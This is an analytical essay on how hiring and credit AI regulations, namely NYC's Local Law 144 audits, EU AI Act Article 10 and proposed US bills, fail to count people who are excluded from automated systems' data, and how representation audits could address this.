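Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the auditor finds the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward, and then computes

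impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, though US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

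The calculation covers only people who have applied for a specific job "in the format required by the employer", so it leaves out anyone who gives up halfway through the form. The same department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, adds that employers need no audit when they use software to search a bank of résumés, contact possible candidates or invite applications. Employers also don't have to act on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

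Suppose an employer uses one tool to search a résumé bank and invite people to apply, and another to screen the applicants.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the résumé bank | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Invited, and applied | 400 | 100 | |
| Selected for an interview | 200 | 50 | |
| Selection rate among applicants | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Selection rate among qualified people | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |

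The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00. The first tool left out 900 qualified women, but the law doesn't require an audit of that tool. A qualified woman who never posted a résumé wouldn't appear in either tool's records.

The calculation also excludes some applicants. The auditor must report how many people have no recorded sex or race, but leaves them out of the rates. The auditor may also skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they publish the group's numbers and give a reason. In the city's example, the tool assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The example also has 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, few enough that an auditor could skip their impact ratio.

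Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 of these audits that they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. To see how much this could matter, suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* known applicants from one group, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to this group, then

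*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the city's example, the tool selected 52 of 119 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.85. With 250 unknown applicants, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.27, if the tool rejected all of them, to 1.58, if it selected all of them.

Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had no recorded group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if those applicants all belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

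The city doesn't let auditors infer applicants' race or sex when that information is missing. An auditor with too few records may instead use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Some auditors used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants, which can't reveal anything about how the tool treats real ones.

Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

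### The EU's rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and lending. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's main rule on data as it stood in July 2026. Under Article 10(3), the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, including for the people on whom it will be used. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying with the Act, and allow for the place and setting where the system will operate.

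This rule was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It now applies from December 2, 2027, to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 without Article 10 ever applying to it.

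Article 10 comes closer to a coverage requirement than New York's law does. A developer who trained a credit model on data that included no renters would struggle to call the data representative of borrowers. But the article covers the data used to build and test a system, not the people who get no result once it is running. The test data could include many renters, and the finished system could still fail to match many renters' records.

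Developers also partly control the comparison, because they define the system's intended purpose. A company that says its product scores "people with a credit file" could argue that its data need to represent only those people. The article doesn't specify how representative the data must be, or require developers to check them against an external benchmark.

The 2026 amendments made it easier to measure differences between groups. A new Article 4a lets developers use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, when they have no other effective way to detect and correct bias. Organizations that use AI systems may do the same, but the article doesn't require them to look for bias. Anyone who uses sensitive data this way must keep it secure, delete it after correcting the bias, and not give other parties access to it. The ban on sharing could make it hard for an outside auditor to compare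 the records with a census or survey.

### Federal policy in the United States

Exclusion often results from a neutral requirement, such as having a credit file, rather than from intent. US law deals with such requirements mainly through disparate-impact claims, which the federal government has been abandoning. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give these claims low priority (Executive Order 14281).

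The CFPB's 2026 rule on equal credit rejects disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to NCLC, a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it. States can still set stricter standards, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among those that do. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims because Congress wrote them into employment law. But federal agencies now have less reason to ask lenders and employers whom they exclude.

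The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) takes a more direct approach. The bill would require large companies to assess automated systems that affect access to jobs, credit, housing, healthcare and other important services. Tucker writes that it doesn't address algorithmic exclusion. That is mostly right, but companies would have to document how representative their data are, how they measured this, and what they assumed about the population they use the system on.

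The requirement has several weaknesses. Companies would have to meet it only "to the extent possible", and compare performance between groups only for traits they have information about. They would send the Federal Trade Commission a yearly summary, but its required contents don't include representativeness. A company that found its data missed a third of one group would have to report this only if it had identified a likely material harm to consumers.

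LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate bill, introduced in June 2025, as pending in committee. LegiScan gives the same status for the House version, introduced that September. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first.

### What Tucker wants the law to say

In her December 2025 proposal, Tucker recommends three changes to US bills on algorithmic bias, with similar ones for the EU's AI Act:

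1. Where a bill refers to "bias, discrimination, and other harms", it should also name exclusion.
2. Organizations should carry out "representation audits" to identify people who may lack the data the system needs.
3. Auditors should have to look for the risks of missing data and missing outputs, as well as known bias.

Tucker also suggests that when people ask a credit agency to explain a decision, it should tell them which missing data could have changed the result. US credit scores usually count mortgage payments but not rent. Black households occupy 19% of rented homes but 8% of owner-occupied ones, so this omission affects them disproportionately. A renter who learned that years of punctual payments were missing could try to add them, though one company charges renters $5 a month to report their rent. Tucker warns that forcing landlords to report it could push rents up.

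The proposal is deliberately limited to finding exclusion and doesn't cover how an organization should respond to it. Companies could start looking for excluded people without a new law. Burnham advises them to count the people for whom a system makes no prediction, treat each case as a failure, and compare the people in their data with those they mean to serve.

These checks, which Tucker expects to be easy to administer, rely on software that can count blank fields and missing scores but not people who have no row in the data. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and its system returns no score for 40 of them. Another 500 people wanted a loan but didn't apply because they had no credit file. The lender would report that 4% of outputs were missing, although 540 of the 1,500 people who wanted a loan, or 36%, got no score. It could reduce its reported figure to zero by blocking those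 40 people from submitting the form, but the same 540 people would still have no score.

She also argues that missing data may be easier to track than discrimination, because companies often don't know people's race or other protected traits. An auditor can count blank fields without knowing anyone's race, but needs to know applicants' race to find out whether Black applicants have more blank fields than white applicants. That information is often missing in New York's audits.

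A rule on missing outputs would still be worth having because it would cost little and reveal some failures. Lawmakers would also have to require a comparison with an external benchmark so that auditors could find people who have no row in the data. Tucker's representation audits could include this comparison, but she doesn't specify it.

### When being counted does harm

Tucker gives two examples of systems that harm the people they find. Palantir's software helps US immigration officers find undocumented people. The Department of Government Efficiency used federal housing data to identify public-housing residents who live with undocumented people, so that the government could remove the whole household. Tucker would therefore apply her proposal only where a prediction makes the person better off.

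Albert and Delano likewise argue that whether to include people depends on who benefits from the technology. They link the question to "predatory inclusion", in which a business offers people access to something they previously lacked, but on exploitative terms. For example, a lender could improve its coverage of poor neighborhoods by selling residents loans that most of them can't afford.

This objection defeats any duty to bring more people into a system that exists to deport or punish them, but it doesn't rule out measuring the system's coverage. The studies of police records in New York and Oakland measured coverage without adding anyone to a police database.

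An audit of a lender should count people as covered only if they can get a loan on ordinary terms. Otherwise, the lender could raise its coverage by selling exploitative loans.

Tucker's exemption is harder to apply when a system's purpose can change. Families gave the housing agency their details to get a home, and another part of the government then used the data against them. An auditor can't guarantee that this won't happen again, which is a good reason to publish only totals for each group and let the people concerned decide whether to give the agency their names.

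### People who choose to stay out

Some people avoid credit cards and smartphones to keep companies from collecting data about them. Tucker exempts anyone who is missing by choice, but their absence looks the same in the records as the absence of people who had no choice. So a company could claim that everyone missing from its data prefers to be left out.

The choice not to apply may also be less free than it looks, as when someone doesn't apply for a loan because they expect to be refused. An auditor can only find out whether people chose freely by asking them.

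Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a city discount and 600 get it. The auditor interviews a random sample of the other 400 and estimates that 100 of them understand the offer and don't want it. Coverage is 60% of everyone eligible, or 67% of those who want the discount (600 out of 900). The auditor should publish both figures, and the city should leave the 100 alone. People's right to refuse limits what an organization may do after an audit, but it isn't a reason to skip the audit.

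### Collecting data about the missing

A duty to find excluded people could give governments and companies an excuse to watch everyone. Tucker again proposes exempting people who opt out. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone would first have to identify those people, perhaps by collecting the data they wanted to keep private.

An auditor can look for excluded people without a file on everyone, because a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen people can estimate coverage for a whole city. The auditor can destroy the names afterward, and the organization that runs the AI system never has to see them. Census totals and other existing statistics can reveal some gaps without new interviews. The conditions in the EU's Article 4a would be a sensible minimum for these audits, with an exception that lets an independent auditor handle the data.

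An auditor who destroys the names as a precaution can't go back to help the people who turned out to be eligible, so interviewers should tell them how to apply during the visit. The privacy objection rules out a permanent register of excluded people, but not a small, temporary sample.

### Poor scores and the cost of audits

If regulators penalize missing outputs, companies may produce inaccurate ones. Suppose a lender scores 900 of 1,000 applicants and misjudges 90 of them. A new rule requires it to score the other 100, using what little data it has, and it misjudges 40. The share of applicants without a score falls from 10% to zero, but the number of people misjudged rises from 90 to 130.

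Tucker replies that auditors can examine a bad score and find out what went wrong. She adds that organizations might otherwise avoid rules on accuracy by returning nothing. Both points are fair, and in this example the rule gives 60 people a correct score. But it also moves 40 others from exclusion to mistreatment, because they now get wrong scores and may have trouble proving it.

The objection is a sound argument against requiring a score for everybody, but not against requiring a report of how many people got no score, alongside the error rate for those who got one. If only reporting were required, a lender could send people it can't score to a loan officer without having to hide that it couldn't score them.

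Tucker expects the cost to be modest. Her proposal doesn't require companies to collect new kinds of data, many companies already check for gaps when they test their models, and ignoring exclusion could lead to lawsuits. Her argument is convincing for blank fields and missing scores, but finding people with no row in the data takes outside data or fieldwork. Outside data can be cheap, as in the $518 test of Experian, but fieldwork usually costs more.

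Cost therefore limits what regulators can reasonably demand, but they could demand more when the stakes are higher. Every organization that uses AI for important decisions could report its missing outputs. Those with many customers could also compare their coverage with a census or survey. Regulators could reserve fieldwork for systems that control access to necessities such as food or medical care, and for cases where the cheaper checks reveal a large gap.

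The Algorithmic Accountability Act would mainly cover companies with over $50 million in annual receipts or data on more than a million people, households or devices. That would spare small businesses, but size is a poor guide to harm. A small contractor that decides who gets food aid in one county can do more damage by missing people than a large retailer can by leaving them out of a coupon offer. Several lenders serving the same town could share the cost of one survey, since they all need to know about the same adults.
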